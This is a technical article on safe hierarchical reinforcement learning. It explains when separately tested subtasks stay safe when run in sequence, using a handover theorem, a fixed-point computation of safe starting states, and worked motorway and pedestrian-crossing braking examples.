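# Safety in hierarchical reinforcement learning: when ending one subtask and starting the next keeps the whole agent safe

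## How hierarchical agents are built and what "safe" means for them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Hierarchical reinforcement learning splits a long task into subtasks. Each subtask has its own learned behaviour, and a higher level of the agent chooses which subtask to run next. A self-driving car might have separate subtasks for following the vehicle ahead, changing lanes and pulling over. Designers can train, test and reuse each behaviour separately. The safety question is whether behaviours that passed their own tests stay safe when the agent runs them one after another.

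### States, policies and subtasks

The standard model of a decision problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability p(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Most work adds a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward t steps away counts only γᵗ as much as one now. The discounted sum of rewards is called the return. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state, and learning is the search for a policy with a high expected return.

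Nothing in an ordinary MDP lasts longer than one step. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, added courses of action that do, under the name "options". An option is what "subtask" means from here on, and it has three parts:

- an initiation set I, the states in which the subtask may start;
- a policy π, which picks the actions while the subtask runs;
- a termination condition β, where β(s) is the probability that the subtask stops on arriving in state s.

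Sutton and colleagues give the example of a subtask for docking a robot with its battery charger, where I is the set of states in which the charger is within sight. The robot takes an action from π, arrives in a new state, stops there with probability β and otherwise takes another action. They set β to 1 when the robot has docked and also when it leaves I because it has lost sight of the charger. The subtask's exit states, the states in which it can actually end, therefore include failures as well as successes.

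The upper level's policy, called the high-level policy, selects a subtask whose initiation set contains the current state. That subtask chooses an action at every timestep until its termination condition is met, and then the high-level policy selects again. De Cooman and Suykens (2025), in *Learning to Drive Safely with Hybrid Options*, argue that this arrangement suits motorway driving, because a driver needs both quick changes of speed and slow changes of lane.

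Seen from above, then, decisions come at irregular intervals. Sutton and colleagues showed that an MDP with a fixed set of options, each run to its end, forms a semi-Markov decision process: a decision problem in which each choice takes a variable, possibly random, amount of time. For each state and subtask, the semi-Markov model holds the joint probability of where the subtask ends and how long it takes, plus the expected reward collected on the way. Planning gets much shorter as a result. In a grid of four rooms, with a hallway as the goal, subtasks that walk to a hallway let their planner value every cell accurately after two sweeps. With single-cell moves, two sweeps had reached only the cells within two steps of the goal. (The example is a favourable one, as they say, because the goal was also the endpoint of a subtask.)

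This compression can hide safety violations because a model of endpoints and durations omits what happened in between. If a car clips a cyclist halfway through a lane change and drives on, the end state may look normal. The designer has to account for the collision, either by penalizing it or by making it a terminal state.

Many hierarchical agents have no subtasks in this full sense. In HIRO, which Nachum, Gu and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, the upper policy issues a new goal every c steps and the lower policy tries to reach it. Fixed intervals remain in use. In *Hierarchical Time-aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning* (2026), the upper policy chooses a subgoal every H steps, and a segment ends early only if the whole episode does. In their survey *Discovering Temporal Structure*, Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues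 (2025) treat a fixed duration as a special case of the termination condition and note that researchers often assume a subtask may start anywhere.

In option terms, such a fixed-interval method has an initiation set that covers every state and a termination condition that depends only on elapsed time. The exit state is wherever the agent is when the time runs out, which for a car could be astride a lane marking. One badly chosen subgoal can also mean wrong actions until the next decision. If a subtask instead ends when its subgoal is complete, the agent has to recognize completion. As the lecture slides of Stanford's *Hierarchy in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* point out, this is hard, and an agent that misjudges it can get stuck permanently.

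### Four meanings of "safe"

Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, call the term "safe RL" heavily overloaded. They find it used for consistent performance, for respecting constraints, for having the right objective and for accepting human intervention. Even the first two of these cover several incompatible definitions. Write U for the unsafe set, the states the agent must never enter, such as a collision. Four definitions matter for hierarchical agents:

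1. The agent never enters U. Formally, Pr(sₜ ∈ U for some t) = 0.
2. The agent enters U with at most a stated probability: Pr(sₜ ∈ U for some t) ≤ δ.
3. Expected cumulative cost stays under a limit: E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d. Here c is a cost attached to each step, kept separate from the reward. An MDP with such a limit is a constrained MDP.
4. The return varies little from one episode to the next: Var(return) stays below some bound.

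*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists versions of all four. The expected-cost limit is the easiest to misread. The survey lists it among the most popular because cost then has the same mathematical form as reward, so the usual algorithms carry over.

*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives an example that shows why. The cost limit is 25 per episode. Out of 100 episodes, 90 have zero cost and 10 have a cost of 100 each, so the mean cost is 10 and the policy meets the limit. If a cost of 100 represents a crash, the policy crashes in one episode out of ten. It therefore fails the first definition, and it fails the second for any δ below 10%.

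The same damage limit can lead to different behavior depending on whether it applies to every episode or only to the average. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) compares two policies in a tiny MDP where moving left earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, and moving right does neither. If damage must stay within 5 with probability one, the best policy moves left five times and then right. If only expected damage must stay within 5, the best policy moves left with probability 5/6 each time. Both earn 5 on average, but the second policy does no damage in a sixth of its episodes and 11 units or more in about 13% of them.

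Under some conditions, a cost limit does control the chance of a crash. Wachi and colleagues use the fact that the probability of at least one violation cannot exceed the expected number of violations. So if each unsafe step costs 1, with no discounting, a limit of 0.01 keeps the crash probability at or below 1%. A limit of 25 gives no information, because no probability exceeds 1. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds a similar bound into the cost function and concludes that the cost and probability constraints are still not equivalent. Meeting the cost limit is sufficient but not necessary. For example, an agent that enters U in one episode out of 100 and then stays there for 500 steps meets a 1% chance limit, but its expected cost is 5.

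Discounting makes this problem worse, particularly for long tasks. With γ = 0.99, a crash at step 300 adds only 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049, to the discounted cost, so a policy certain to crash at that step would satisfy a limit of 0.05.

An expected cost calculated from the start of the task can also hide high costs later on. According to *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026), low costs early in a task can offset these, so a policy can meet its overall budget and still behave unacceptably after certain histories. In the paper's example, a robot arrives in a crowded passage, and the collision risk from that point on is what matters. For a hierarchical agent, the risk from that point on matters in the same way at every switch between subtasks.

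Low variability differs from the other meanings of "safe" because it doesn't measure harm. *Safe Option-Critic* (Jain, Khetarpal and Precup, 2018) uses it for hierarchical agents. The "unsafe" cells in the paper's grid world give a random reward between −15 and 15, which averages 0, the same as a normal cell. Avoiding those cells makes an agent more predictable, but the cells are harmless. A delivery robot that hits the same bollard on every trip and always gets the same return has zero variance, while a car that never collides with anything may have a highly variable return because of traffic lights.

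The choice of definition matters in practice because an agent can meet a cost limit on average and still far exceed it in its worst episodes. Tetteh and Fleming tested five standard algorithms for constrained MDPs on three simulated navigation tasks, with a cost limit of 25 per episode. The average cost of the worst tenth of episodes was 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit. Most of the algorithms also exceeded the limit on their mean cost. On one task, constrained policy optimization (CPO) had a mean cost of 19, within the limit, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. Each figure is an average over only a few training runs, so the exact ratios deserve little weight, but no combination of algorithm and task came close to keeping the worst tenth's average within the limit.

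### Safe at what stage, and safe doing what

A standard definition of safe reinforcement learning, which Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez quote from García and Fernández, requires safety "during the learning and/or deployment processes". The "and/or" matters because a policy that ends up safe may have crashed thousands of times during training, which is harmless in a simulator but not on a public road.

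Wachi and colleagues sort algorithms by whether they aim for safety only once learning has converged or guarantee it throughout training. The first kind usually limits a cumulative cost, while the second usually imposes a constraint at every step. Learning from a fixed set of recorded data avoids unsafe actions during training, since the agent does not act in the world while it learns.

Even a claim of safety during training may refer to an average. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) guarantees, with high probability, that every policy tried during learning meets the expected-cost limit, but as the paper makes clear, an individual run may still exceed it. It is therefore useful to count the violations themselves. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) do this in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, where they plot the violations that accumulate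 over training separately from the return. Hierarchical agents face an additional risk during training because the high-level policy tries subtasks in orders that nobody has tested.

Safety is also different from success, because a policy can cut its cost by ceasing to do the task. Tetteh and Fleming therefore judge cost and return together. On one task, CPO had a low mean cost but a return of only 2.9, while three of the other algorithms reached about 25. When Tetteh and Fleming tightened the constraints on that task, return fell towards zero and the worst episodes still went over budget. On simulated running tasks with a speed limit, however, several methods brought the worst episodes within budget and kept their return.

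### Two safe subtasks in a row

All four definitions apply to a whole run of the agent, whereas designers usually test subtasks one at a time. *LodeStar* (2025), a paper on dexterous robot manipulation, describes the resulting "hand-off" failures, in which one skill ends in a state that the next skill cannot handle. *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition* (2026) traces the problem to how skills are tested. A benchmark for a single skill starts the robot from a restored snapshot of a demonstration, but in a full run the same skill starts after the robot has driven around, opened doors and shifted its cameras. The previous skill may have met its own end condition and still have left the robot in a state where the next skill fails.

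One remedy is to train each skill from the states where the previous skill actually ended. *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation* (2026) does this and compares each skill's success rate within the chain to its success rate alone. In this robotics work, a bad handover usually leaves the task unfinished, but in moving traffic it can cause a collision.

A car on a motorway might have two subtasks, "change lane" and "follow". "Change lane" ends as soon as the car is centred in the new lane, and in testing it has never touched another vehicle. "Follow" matches the speed of the vehicle ahead, braking at no more than 3 m/s², and it has never hit that vehicle in tests that began at least 60 metres behind it. Suppose the car changes lane at 120 km/h and ends up 15 metres behind a lorry travelling at 80 km/h. Braking at 3 m/s², the car would need a gap of about 21 metres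 to slow to the lorry's speed without hitting it, so "follow" runs into the back of the lorry. Testing each subtask separately did not reveal this danger, because "follow" was never tested from so close behind another vehicle.

From that state, the car could still have avoided the crash by braking at a little over 4 m/s², but it had no subtask that braked that hard.

The options formalism does not rule this out by itself. If the initiation set of "follow" covers every state, as research often assumes, the high-level policy can start it at 15 metres. If the set correctly excludes gaps that short, "follow" is unavailable and the car has nothing to run. Sutton and colleagues define the sequence "first a, then b" so that the agent omits b if a ends outside b's initiation set. This convention is reasonable for planning, but it does not stop a car that is closing on a lorry at 11 metres per second.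 The car lacks a guarantee that, whatever state "change lane" ends in, some available subtask can continue safely from there.

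## The condition under which safe subtasks make a safe whole

The handover condition requires the guarantee that the car lacks to hold at every exit state of every subtask. "Safely" has to cover the agent's whole future. Otherwise, the agent may complete the next subtask without harm and then have nothing safe left to run. One way to cover the whole future at once is to choose a set of states, W, and make sure that the agent is in W whenever one subtask ends and the next begins.

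### The theorem

Let U be the unsafe set, as before. For a subtask o that starts in state s, let E(s, o) be the set of states in which it can stop, however small the probability. Suppose that three conditions hold:

- Start: the agent begins in a state of W.
- Safe running: in each state of W, the high-level policy picks a subtask that may start there and that has no chance of entering U, from its first state up to and including its last.
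- Handover: for each state s of W and the subtask o that the policy picks there, every state in E(s, o) lies in W.

Then the agent never enters U. This is safety in the strictest of the four senses above, where the probability of entering U is exactly zero. If the high-level policy chooses subtasks at random, the conditions must hold for every subtask it might pick.

The proof is by induction over subtasks. The claim is that each time the high-level policy makes a choice, the agent is in W and has not yet entered U. At the first choice, the agent is in W by the start condition, and no state of W is in U because safe running covers a subtask's first state. Suppose the claim is true at some choice. The agent then avoids U for as long as the chosen subtask runs. If the subtask never ends, the agent never enters U. If it ends, the agent is back in W by the handover condition, so the claim is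 true at the next choice.

The induction covers every time step because each subtask takes at least one action before it can stop. The state at time t therefore falls within one of the first t + 1 subtasks, all of which avoid U. If subtasks could end without taking an action, the agent might switch between them forever at a single time step, and the induction would not cover any later step.

W only has to contain the states in which subtasks start. A car can be outside W halfway through a lane change, provided that it is back in W when the manoeuvre ends. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats an ordinary action as a subtask that lasts one step. If every subtask is a single action, W is an invariant set, meaning that each of its states has an action that is certain to keep the agent inside. Designers can also impose a stricter condition and keep the agent inside one invariant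 set throughout every subtask.

Under the theorem, a designer checks each subtask against W once and doesn't have to test sequences. With 20 subtasks, there are 8,000 possible sequences of three, and the number grows twentyfold with each subtask added to the sequence. *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Neary, Verginis and colleagues, 2021) uses a stricter rule, under which each subtask's exit set must lie either wholly inside or wholly outside every subtask's entry set.

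### What happens when one condition fails

Each of the three conditions is necessary for the proof, and a small example is enough to show it.

Suppose a delivery robot's subtasks all keep it on the ground floor, and let W be the ground floor away from the stairs. Safe running and handover both hold. But the start condition fails if somebody switches the robot on at the top of the stairs, where its first move may tip it over.

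Another example is a forklift that fetches pallets. Its subtask starts and ends in the same loading bay, which is in W, but the route crosses a walkway, where the forklift sometimes hits a pedestrian. The subtask meets the start and handover conditions but fails the safe running condition. Giving the forklift another subtask that safely uses a different aisle doesn't fix this, because the condition applies to the subtask that the high-level policy picks.

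The motorway example from the previous section violates only the handover condition. "Change lane" causes no collision, but it can end 15 metres behind a slower lorry, which is too close for "follow" to brake in time. The two basic repairs for any failed handover are restricting a subtask and adding one. Here, the designer can forbid lane changes that could end with too short a gap, or add a subtask that brakes at 8 m/s². The added subtask needs less than 8 metres to brake safely at the car's closing speed, so the lane change can safely end 15 metres behind the lorry.

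The strict form of the condition allows no exceptions, however rare. A lane change that ends too close to another vehicle once in a thousand runs violates it, even though testing is much less likely to reveal this problem than one that occurs in every run.

### Computing the safe starting set

A designer could choose W by guessing a set and checking it. But any given collection of subtasks has a largest set that works, and if the problem is finite, a short procedure finds it.

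For any set of states X, define

F(X) = { s : some subtask o may start in s, avoids U throughout, and has E(s, o) ⊆ X }.

F(X) contains the states from which the agent can run one subtask safely and be sure of ending in X. Some high-level policy satisfies safe running and handover on W exactly when W ⊆ F(W). Any union of sets with this property also has it, because each state can keep the subtask that worked for it before. The union of all such sets is therefore the largest one, and it is the safe starting set, W*. It satisfies F(W*) = W*, so it is a fixed point of F. It is called the greatest fixed point because it contains all the others.

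The procedure for computing it starts with all the states outside U. Each round removes every state that has no subtask that both runs safely and is certain to end in a remaining state. The procedure stops when a round removes nothing.

In this example, the agent moves among six states: 1 to 4, a parking space P where it may wait forever, and a hazard H. Subtask a starts in state 1 and ends in 2 or 3. Subtask b leads from 2 to P, and subtask c leads from 3 to 4. The only subtask available in 4 is d, which usually leads to P but may hit H. Waiting counts as a one-step subtask that starts and ends in P.

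| Round | What pruning removes | States left |
|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | H, which is the unsafe set | 1, 2, 3, 4, P |
| 1 | 4, because d may hit H | 1, 2, 3, P |
| 2 | 3, because c ends in 4 | 1, 2, P |
| 3 | 1, because a may end in 3 | 2, P |
| 4 | Nothing | 2, P |

The safe starting set is {2, P}. A check that looked only one subtask ahead would have missed the problem in state 1, because the danger is three subtasks away. Subtask a is safe while it runs, and each of its two exit states has a subtask that is safe while it runs.

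If we add a safe subtask e that starts in state 1 and always ends in state 2, state 1 passes every round because e's only exit state stays in the set. The safe starting set becomes {1, 2, P}. State 3 is still excluded, so a is still a bad choice in state 1. The computation therefore yields both the safe starting set and a list of permitted subtasks for each state in it. The high-level policy can choose freely from that list, for example to maximize reward. Adding a subtask never shrinks the safe starting set, since every earlier choice remains available.

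If pruning removes a state in round k, an agent starting from that state has some chance of entering U, or of being left with no subtask to run, within k subtasks, whatever the high-level policy does. The designer can fix this only by changing the subtasks.

"Some chance" may be small, however. If a ends in 3 one time in ten, and d hits the hazard one time in ten, an agent that starts in 1 without subtask e has a 1% chance of reaching H. State 1 would be acceptable under the second definition of safety with a permitted probability of 2%, but the strict set excludes it because pruning depends only on which outcomes are possible, not on how likely they are.

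The procedure needs to start with every state and remove states from the set. In this example, starting with an empty set and adding states once their safety is certain would never add any. P belongs in the set only because waiting in P leads back to P, so P qualifies only if it is already there. Adding states finds only those from which the agent is sure to reach a subtask that never ends, whereas removing states also finds those where the agent stays safe by switching subtasks for ever.

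With n states, the procedure stops after at most n + 1 rounds, since every round but the last removes at least one state. The rounds take little computation, but finding E(s, o), the list of states in which a subtask can end, takes a lot, particularly when the policy is a neural network and the states are continuous positions and speeds.

### Stopping, running on and interrupting

The theorem implies that guaranteeing a subtask will end is not enough to keep the whole agent safe, although designers sometimes treat this guarantee as a safety feature in itself because it returns control to the high-level policy before anything has gone wrong. Subtask c, for example, always ends, but it ends in state 4.

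A safety score for a single subtask can have the same blind spot. Ascari and colleagues compute the probability that a subtask is safe by working step by step along its run:

P(safe | s, o) = E[ P(safe | s, a) · ( β(s′) + (1 − β(s′)) · P(safe | s′, o) ) ].

The average is over the subtask's next action a and the next state s′. The subtask continues with probability 1 − β(s′), in which case the calculation multiplies in the safety of the rest of its run. It stops with probability β(s′), and the calculation then includes no further safety terms. If the score for each action covers only that action's own step, c scores a perfect 1 in state 3. Ascari and colleagues also assume that every subtask ends within a fixed number of steps. This ensures that their equation has a unique solution, but it does not constrain what happens after the subtask ends.

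Conversely, a subtask that stays safe forever doesn't have to end, just as a parked car can stay parked. If o never stops when it starts in s, then E(s, o) is empty and the handover condition is automatically true. Much of the literature nevertheless assumes that subtasks eventually end. *The Termination Critic* (2019), a paper on learning when subtasks should stop, adopts this as a common assumption. There are good performance reasons for it in planning and learning, since an agent that never gets control back cannot finish the rest of its task, but safety does not depend on it.

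The exception is a guarantee with a time limit. For example, a drone's "hover" subtask may be safe only for the 20 minutes its battery lasts. The subtask has to end before then, in a state from which the drone can still land. The same applies if a proof of safety relies on a five-second forecast of where other vehicles will be. The tidy way to handle this is to include the remaining time in the state. "Hovering with one minute left" is then a different state from "hovering with 15 minutes left", and the handover condition applies as usual.

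Interruption changes which states count as exit states. Sutton and colleagues proposed letting the agent interrupt a subtask to improve performance. *Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options* (2021) describes how the agent checks during a subtask whether a new one might give a better expected outcome, and switches if so. If the high-level policy can interrupt a subtask at any step, every state the agent visits during it is a possible exit state and must be in W.

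Some subtasks meet this condition automatically. Suppose that a subtask's actions depend only on the current state and that it may start in any state it passes through. The high-level policy can then always select the same subtask again and continue, which is as safe as not interrupting it, so all the intermediate states belong to the safe starting set. A lane change that may start only from the centre of a lane lacks this guarantee. If the high-level policy interrupts it halfway, the car is astride the lane marking and cannot restart the lane change, and the "follow" subtask may never have encountered such a state.

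Even when the intermediate states are in W, the high-level policy still has to pick a permitted subtask in each of them. If it switches to whichever subtask has the highest expected reward, it can violate the safe running condition at any step of the drive. De Cooman and Suykens do not investigate interruptible subtasks, but they include some subtasks that end automatically after one timestep, so that the agent can choose again at any time. Every state the car reaches during these subtasks is therefore a handover.

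The theorem also applies to hierarchies with more than two levels. A high-level policy that satisfies the three conditions becomes a subtask once it has a rule for returning control to a level above, because it then has an initiation set, a way of choosing actions and a termination condition. The theorem can be applied again at the level above, using that level's own set.

However, what the agent can do next may depend on more than the physical state. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* describes a method for deep hierarchies that keeps the active subtasks on a stack, as a programming language does with procedure calls. When a subtask ends, the agent takes it off the stack, along with any parent that has ended at the same moment. The subtasks available next depend on the parent that remains. A cleaning robot near a staircase may be safe if its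 parent subtask is "patrol", which includes "back away", and unsafe if the parent is "vacuum", which does not. In such a hierarchy, W has to contain pairs of a state and a stack, because a set of states alone would not distinguish these two situations.

### Hoare's rule for programs

The underlying argument is older than reinforcement learning. Hoare (1969), in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, introduced the notation P {Q} R, which means that if assertion P is true before program Q starts, assertion R is true when Q finishes. By his rule of composition, if P {Q₁} R₁ and R₁ {Q₂} R, then P {Q₁; Q₂} R, where Q₁; Q₂ means running Q₁ and then Q₂. The middle assertion R₁ describes both the result of the first program and the starting condition for the second. Another of Hoare's rules allows the first program to deliver more than the second requires. For subtasks, this means that the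 exit states of one have to lie inside the safe starting states of the next.

Hoare's rule of iteration is even closer to the theorem. If a piece of code S makes P true again every time it runs, then P is still true after any number of runs. Here P corresponds to W, and S corresponds to "pick a subtask and run it until it ends".

The notation P {Q} R covers only the start and end of a program, so a program may pass through a forbidden state in the middle as long as R holds at the end. That is often harmless in a calculation, but a car cannot undo a collision. The theorem therefore needs the safe running condition as well as the handover condition.

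The other difference is that Hoare's rules describe results only "provided that the program successfully terminates". Many control loops have no planned end, so a statement about their final state is empty. For these loops, the useful part of his rule is the intermediate step, that P is true after every pass. In his own example, a program divides x by y by repeatedly subtracting y, keeping the remainder in r and the count in q, so that x = r + y × q after every pass. If y is 0, the program runs forever without producing an answer, but the equation is still true after every pass. Similarly, an agent can remain safe without ever finishing its task.

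### Chained controllers on a juggling robot

Burridge, Rizzi and Koditschek (1999), in *Sequential Composition of Dynamically Dexterous Robot Behaviors*, applied the idea to a physical machine. A robot arm with a flat paddle had to bounce a ping-pong ball across its workspace and bring it to rest at a chosen spot. A thin horizontal beam blocked the way. The paddle could pass under the beam and the ball could pass over it, but neither could touch the beam, so the robot had to let go of the ball to get it across.

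No single controller could do the whole job, so Burridge and colleagues used 11, each with a domain (the ball states from which it works) and a goal (where it brings the ball). They said that one controller "prepares" another if its goal lies within the other's domain. The juggling controller, for example, does not prepare the "palming" controller, which holds the ball still on the paddle, because a juggled ball has too much vertical energy. A catching controller has to come between them. Burridge and colleagues ranked the controllers by priority, working backwards from the final resting place. As it ran, the robot tested the domains in that order and used the first controller whose domain contained the ball's current state.

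To keep the ball away from obstacles, they shrank each controller's domain to its largest safe part, the largest set of obstacle-free ball states from which every bounce returns the ball to the set. This is the greatest fixed point for a single controller. If every domain is safe, so is the combination of controllers. The robot can switch mid-course, as soon as the ball enters the domain of a higher-priority controller, because every state along the way is in a safe domain.

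Burridge and colleagues ran three experiments of 60 trials each. In the first, which followed the theory exactly, the robot completed 49 trials (82%). In the other 11, it lost the ball at difficult transitions, five times going over the beam and six times between catching and palming. In theory these failures were impossible, but the domains were approximations from simulation and experiment, and noise sometimes carried the ball out of sets that should have held it. The robot also had to infer from camera images which domain the ball was in, and its errors caused 98 brief switches to the wrong controller in the first experiment.

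The second experiment used a more conservative catching domain and added low-priority controllers to catch balls that strayed. These controllers had larger domains that could not be proved safe, so the proof no longer covered everything the robot did. The robot still did better than in the first experiment, completing 57 trials (95%), because the added controllers could act in states that the original set did not cover.

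The third experiment used wild throws, and the robot completed only 23 trials. Most of the balls landed too far away for the arm to reach in time. The start condition failed because the domains described the ball's state but left out the arm's, so a throw could start inside a domain as defined but outside any that worked in practice. Of the 25 well-thrown balls that landed near the paddle, the robot brought 23 to rest.

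Robotics researchers often picture such controllers as funnels, with a wide mouth of starting states and a narrow outlet. Klissarov and colleagues trace the idea from this work into hierarchical reinforcement learning, where the mouth became a subtask's initiation set and the outlet its subgoal. *Funnel Libraries for Real-Time Robust Feedback Motion Planning* (2016) uses funnels that hold only for a limited time, whereas Burridge and colleagues assumed that controllers could run indefinitely. Two time-limited funnels can be joined if the outlet of the first lies inside the mouth of the second. The result is also a funnel, so it can be joined to others to form a longer chain.

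### Recursive feasibility in predictive control

Control engineers met the same problem in model predictive control (MPC). An MPC controller plans the next N steps, carries out the first action and then plans again from the resulting state. A plan can satisfy every constraint for N steps and still lead to a state from which no acceptable plan exists. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s and can brake at 6 m/s², so it needs 75 metres to stop. Its controller plans two seconds ahead. If a stationary obstacle is 70 metres away and there is no room to swerve, the controller can still find a plan that avoids a collision for the next two seconds, even though the car can no longer avoid the crash.

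Recursive feasibility rules this out. *Receding-Constraint Model Predictive Control using a Learned Approximate Control-Invariant Set* (2023) defines it to mean that if the planning problem has a solution at the first step, it has one at every later step, assuming no disturbances and no errors in the model. The classical way to guarantee this is to require every plan to end in a terminal set that is control-invariant, meaning that from each of its states some action keeps the system inside. At the next step, the controller can reuse the rest of the old plan and add one action that stays in the set, so it always has a feasible plan even if it doesn't find a better one. For subtasks, this means that every plan ends in a state from which the agent can continue safely.

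The choice of terminal set trades simplicity against freedom of movement. The simplest choice is a state of rest. For the car above, every plan would then have to end at a standstill within two seconds, so the car could never drive faster than about 12 m/s. The tutorial *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control* (2021) notes that a longer planning horizon helps. It also covers the other extreme, where the terminal set is the largest control-invariant set. A plan then exists from exactly the states in that set, and a longer horizon adds none. This set is the counterpart of the safe starting set. *Parallel-Constraint Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes control-invariant sets as extremely challenging to compute in general when the dynamics or constraints are nonlinear.

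An incorrect terminal set may provide no guarantee. In *Recursively Feasible Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Time-Varying Linear Systems* (2024), a simulated vehicle stayed within its constraints when the terminal set accounted for every way its dynamics might vary. When the set accounted only for the nominal dynamics, or when there was no terminal set, some runs reached a state from which the controller could find no plan.

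Perez, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) show in *On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints* that the guarantee can hold without the terminal constraint. They extend each plan with a tail of additional steps and multiply the tail's cost by a large weight. The tail is known to handle a region Ω around the target state. They prove that if the main part of an optimal plan ends outside Ω, it must have been outside Ω throughout, which gives the plan a high cost. An optimal plan with a cost below a certain threshold must therefore reach Ω by the end of its main part. The cost then falls at each step, so the system stays below the threshold. The states below the threshold thus form an invariant set, which grows with the weight. This method avoids designing the terminal set by hand, but the guarantee still depends on starting inside an invariant set.

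### A current example from motorway driving

Li, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Hierarchical Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, apply these ideas to a simulated car that chooses between manoeuvres on a three-lane road. At each step, the car decides whether to keep or change lanes, and whether to speed up, cruise or slow down. In their first test, it plans three decisions ahead, or 2.4 seconds. The other vehicles might do several things, so the plan has to keep a safe distance with a stated probability across all of their manoeuvres that are likely enough for the planner to include.

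They prove recursive feasibility by assuming that a cautious baseline policy exists which, from any feasible starting point, satisfies all the constraints and reaches a goal mode in finite time. The rest of the proof follows the classical pattern. At each new step, the car drops the action it has just taken, keeps the other two and adds one action from the baseline policy. The result is an acceptable plan, so the planner always has at least one.

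The planning problem contains no terminal set, so it does not force a plan to end where the baseline policy works. The assumption supplies this instead, so it takes the place of the handover condition. Li and colleagues consider it reasonable because simple rule-based strategies can be designed to guarantee the constraints, but their own experiments give some reason for caution. For comparison, they also tested a rule-based driver built from two standard traffic models. While it was changing lanes, a car behind it in the new lane started to accelerate. The rules did not cover this case, so the driver carried on and the other car had to brake abruptly. This driver was not the baseline policy of the proof, and it would not have qualified as one.

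The proof also has a gap between one plan and the next, because it does not show that the reused plan is still acceptable under the planner's new predictions of where the other vehicles will be. The plan was acceptable under the old predictions, but the vehicles have since moved, and the model's random noise puts no firm limit on how far they are from where the car expected them. A strict guarantee would require the baseline policy to be safe for everything the other vehicles might do, and W to include their positions and speeds as well as the car's own.

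## A worked example of a car approaching a pedestrian crossing

A car drives along a street at 10 m/s (36 km/h) towards a pedestrian crossing with a stop line in front of it. The car has four subtasks. Cruise holds 10 m/s, Yield brakes to a stop before the line, Cross drives over the crossing at constant speed, and Wait keeps the car stationary. The unsafe set contains every state in which the moving car touches a pedestrian. At first, the state includes only the car's distance d from the line and its speed v. Under the handover condition, each subtask must end at a distance and speed from which another subtask can safely continue.

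### Where Yield can safely start

The brakes slow the car by b = 5 m/s², and half a second passes between the decision to brake and the moment the brakes act. The stopping distance is therefore

D(v) = 0.5v + v²/(2b).

At 10 m/s, the car covers 5 metres during the delay and 10 metres while braking, so it needs 15 metres to stop. Yield is safe only if it starts when d ≥ 15.

Suppose Cruise ends 12 metres before the line. The car travels 5 metres before the brakes act, which leaves 7 metres for braking. It crosses the line at √(10² − 2 × 5 × 7), or about 5.5 m/s, and stops 3 metres beyond it, on the crossing. As in the motorway example, neither subtask looks faulty on its own.

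Ending Cruise at 15 metres fixes the problem only if the high-level policy can choose a new subtask at that moment. If it can choose only every 2 seconds, the car travels 20 metres between choices, so Cruise is a safe choice only at 35 metres or more. If the policy picks Cruise at 34 metres, it can't choose again until 14 metres, and the car passes the line at about 3.2 m/s even if the policy switches to Yield then. It therefore has to pick Yield at 34 metres, 1.9 seconds earlier than the braking distance alone would require.

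These distances agree with a result that Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, proved with a computer theorem prover. In their model, a robot never hits a stationary obstacle if it drives on only when the obstacle is further away than

v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv),

and otherwise brakes. Here A is the robot's maximum acceleration and ε is the longest time before its next decision takes effect. With A = 0, the formula gives 15 metres for ε = 0.5 and 35 metres for ε = 2.5, which is the 2-second interval plus the delay. It also covers a version of Cruise that does not hold its speed exactly. If the car might be accelerating at 2 m/s² during the half-second delay, it needs 17.35 metres, because it both travels further before braking and brakes from a higher speed. *SafeGuardPF* (2016) describes a verified controller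 of this kind as two modes, Drive and Brake, which correspond closely to Cruise and Yield.

On a slippery road with b = 3 m/s², the stopping distance at 10 m/s rises to about 21.7 metres. The old initiation set, which is correct only for a dry road, still lets Yield start at 15 metres. From there the car passes the line at 6.3 m/s, faster than in the 12-metre failure, even though this time Yield started within its initiation set.

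A designer can add an estimate of the road's grip to the state, so that Yield starts earlier when the road is slippery. Assuming the worst grip all the time would make Yield start much earlier than necessary on dry roads. Graubohm, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments*, note that a car in winter may brake at less than 1 m/s². At exactly 1 m/s², the example car would need 55 metres to stop. For their own calculations they assume braking of 6.5 m/s², which they put at the lower end for ordinary cars, and a reaction time of 1 second. Sensors may need 0.4 seconds or less to detect and track a new road user, but the brakes take further time to respond. With the paper's braking and reaction time, a car travelling at 10 m/s needs 17.7 metres to stop. This is further than the example car needs on a dry road, because the longer delay outweighs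 the stronger braking.

### The gap between Yield and Cross

A car that is too close to stop may still get across in time. Suppose a pedestrian will reach the car's path in T seconds. To be clear by then, the car has to cover the d metres to the line, the 4-metre width of the crossing and its own length of 4.5 metres. Cross is therefore safe if d + 8.5 ≤ vT, or

d ≤ vT − 8.5.

When T = 2 and the car is travelling at 10 m/s, Cross is safe from 11.5 metres or less, and Yield is safe from 15 metres or more. Neither is safe between those distances. At 12 metres, for example, Cross takes 2.05 seconds, which is 0.05 seconds too long.

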